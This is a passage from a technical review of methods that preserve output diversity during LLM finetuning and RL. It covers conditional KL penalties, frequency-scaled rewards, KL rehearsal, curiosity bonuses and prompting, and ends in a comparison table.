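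$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(w_\theta\|w)+w_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta^{+}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+})+(1-w_\theta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta^{-}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-})$$

The first part penalizes the model for becoming more accurate, and the last part penalizes it for changing its mix of wrong answers. Only the middle part preserves the variety of correct answers. The conditional KL penalty keeps only $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta^{+}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+})$. In the five-response example, the filtered distribution has an ordinary penalty of 0.69 nats and a conditional penalty of zero. A model that always answers B has a conditional penalty of 0.82 nats.

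In training, the penalty on a correct answer depends on how much its probability has risen compared with the other correct answers. Suppose a model samples three correct answers to a problem. Two have become twice as likely as under the reference model, and the third has become eight times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.69, 0.69 and 2.08, with an average of 1.16. The third answer therefore loses $0.92\beta$ of reward, and the other two gain $0.46\beta$ each. If all three had become eight times as likely, their rewards would not change, whereas the ordinary penalty would subtract $2.08\beta$ from each.

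Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics with GRPO. A conditional penalty of strength 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty of 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy over 20 passes through the training problems. Without a penalty, the model did better on problems similar to the training set, but its pass@k collapsed on the much harder Apex 2025. Across the tests, the conditional penalty did better than an ordinary one of similar strength.

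These results support the idea that drift among correct answers harms performance on hard problems, though they come from one small model. The penalty needs at least two correct answers to the same problem. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, a group of eight samples contains at least two correct answers only about 6 per cent of the time, so the penalty gives hard problems little direct protection. It also preserves the reference odds, so a correct method that was rare before training stays rare.

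### Dividing the reward by frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the loss of diversity to the larger updates that common outcomes receive. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common outcomes no longer grow faster just because they are common. Training can then settle at probabilities proportional to reward. For example, rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.37, 0.33, 0.30, 0 and 0.

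On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, this reduced the distance between the trained model's outcomes and the proportional target by 89 per cent compared with GRPO. In four dimensions the reduction was only 29 per cent. Both methods had an entropy bonus, so encouraging randomness was not enough on its own to prevent the collapse.

The method estimates an outcome's probability from its share of the samples in a group, which works for places on a grid but not for free text. If all eight responses in a group are different strings, each has a frequency of one eighth, so every reward is multiplied by eight, and GRPO cancels the change when it rescales the rewards. The method can affect language only if a program detects when two texts express the same outcome and the task has several good outcomes. Rewards for poor answers must also be close to zero, because a thousand mediocre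 outcomes with a reward of 0.1 each would together get a hundred times the probability of one perfect answer with a reward of 1.

### Other divergences and rehearsal

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues call the reverse KL penalty a primary cause of lost diversity. They first have the starting model try each training problem eight times. For Llama, problems solved at least six times go into a rehearsal set and the rest into an exploration set. On the exploration set, the model trains by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. On the rehearsal set, it gets no reward and trains only to stay close to the starting model, using forward KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.

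The forward KL version amounts to supervised finetuning on the starting model's own correct answers, so it combines preferred-sample finetuning with reinforcement learning. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to write database queries. Bird is the test set closest to the training data, and Spider covers other databases. "Single" is the percentage of correct answers when the model always picks the most likely token.

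| Training | Bird: single | Bird: pass@16 | Spider: single | Spider: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL rehearsal | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon rehearsal on all problems | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

Forward KL rehearsal recovered 53 per cent of the pass@16 that GRPO had lost on Bird and 40 per cent on Spider, and it also improved single answers. Rehearsing every problem, including those the model usually got wrong, recovered more of the lost pass@16 but made single answers worse than they were after GRPO.

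These results are better evidence for rehearsal than for the claim about reverse KL. On Bird, the run without a KL penalty lost more pass@16 than the run with reverse KL, and the runs with reverse and forward KL ended almost equal. The advantage of forward KL appeared outside the training data, on mathematics tests, where the model trained on database queries averaged a pass@k of 61.0 per cent with forward KL rehearsal and 48.5 with reverse KL, compared with 60.4 before training. Rehearsal on the model's own correct answers seems to have prevented forgetting.

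Kruszewski and colleagues train models toward the filtered distribution using a family of divergences that ranges from forward KL to near reverse KL. Models trained at the forward end keep more diversity but lose some precision. Lee and colleagues warn that weakening or replacing the usual KL penalty often destabilises training or lowers pass@1.

### Remedies under a learned reward

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, test a way to preserve diversity during RLHF itself. They assume that PPO narrows a model's outputs because the model stops sampling unfamiliar continuations. They train a small extra network to predict the model's internal state after each token, and add its prediction error to the reward as a bonus. The bonus is zero whenever the model picks its most likely token, and it shrinks as a continuation becomes familiar.

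They trained four models to summarise Reddit posts and drew ten summaries of each post at temperature 1. They measured diversity of wording by distinct n-grams and diversity of meaning by embedding similarity. Ordinary RLHF produced less diverse summaries than supervised finetuning, and the table shows how much of that loss the bonus recovered.

| Model | Wording recovered | Meaning recovered | Reward: RLHF → with curiosity |
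|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 37% | 18% | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 8% | 6% | 2.02 → 2.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 8% | 1.14 → 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51% | 11% | 3.33 → 3.49 |

The bonus did not lower reward, but it mostly restored different wordings of similar summaries, as one might expect from a bonus for individual tokens. Too little exploration therefore explains at most a small part of the lost variety in meaning, unless this kind of bonus is a poor way to encourage exploration. The reward scores come from the reward model used in training, so we can't tell from them whether the bonus helped the language model exploit that reward model's mistakes. On Gemma-7B, a competing method that directly rewards differences between samples gave more varied wording, but its reward fell to 1.87.

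*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards a model for answers that differ in meaning and ties those differences to the prompt. During training, the model answers each request under six numbered roles, introduced only by a line such as "You are role 3". Each answer earns a diversity reward for its distance from the most similar of the other five, but only if a reward model scores it above a threshold based on five answers from the original model. Penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages, which are easy ways to make answers look different.

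When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3-8B gave 40 different answers, while the original gave 18. Average accuracy on general tests rose by about 10 points. Without a role in the prompt, the model returns to its standard behaviour, which suits questions with one answer. The variety therefore comes from mixing several output distributions, each of which may still be narrow. The original model had already been post-trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the base model's diversity returned.

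### Remedies without retraining

Users can raise the temperature of a finished model, but text-davinci-002 started producing nonsense before its outputs became more varied. In Yue and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature improved pass@k only slightly.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lost diversity to raters' preference for typical text, and they propose changing the prompt. The user asks for several responses with a probability for each, then picks one at random using those probabilities. The most typical reply to such a request is a list of different answers, so even a model that strongly favors typical replies can produce some variety. But if the model always lists the same five answers, the choice has an entropy of at most 2.3 bits, and the model has to generate all five for the user to get one.

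In tests by Springer and colleagues, a similar prompt that asks for several stories at once closed only part of the gap to the base models. Another method, String Seed of Thought, gives the model a random string as a source of randomness. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that this method produced 16 different shades of blue in 100 answers, slightly fewer than the ordinary prompt. These methods can only draw out variety that the finetuned model can still produce.

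### Comparing the remedies

Each result in the table comes from the paper that proposed the method, except the results for changing the prompt or temperature. The tasks and measures differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Method repaired | Cause addressed | Diversity gained | Quality lost or other price | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Supervised finetuning | Loss lowers every alternative | 5 to 8 points with repeated sampling | Probabilities no longer match the data | 3B to 70B |
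| Annotations | Supervised finetuning | Narrow finetuning data | About 85% of the gap in stories | Annotated pretraining | 2.5B for this figure |
| MARA | Reinforcement learning | Target favours few responses | Reported gain | Ignores quality differences above the threshold | Language and chemical models |
| Conditional KL | Reinforcement learning, checkable answers | Drift among correct answers | Higher pass@k than ordinary KL | Little protection on hard problems | 1.7B |
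| Inverse-probability scaling | Reinforcement learning | Larger updates for common outcomes | 29 to 89% closer to the target on grids | Needs outcomes a program can count | Grid, language and chemical models |
| Forward KL rehearsal | Reinforcement learning, checkable answers | Reverse KL and forgetting | 40 to 53% of lost pass@16 | Eight trial answers per problem | 8B for this figure |
| Curiosity bonus | RLHF | Too little exploration | 6 to 18% of lost variety in meaning | Extra network, no loss of reward | 1B to 7B |
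| Numbered roles | Reinforcement learning, learned reward | Reward ignores variety | 40 shades of blue, up from 18 | A separate prompt for each role | 8B |
| Asking for several answers | Either, after training | Habit of giving one typical answer | Part of the gap in stories | Longer outputs | 0.5B to 72B |
| Higher temperature | Either, after training | Overly sharp probabilities | Slight gain in pass@k | Nonsense at high settings | Several |
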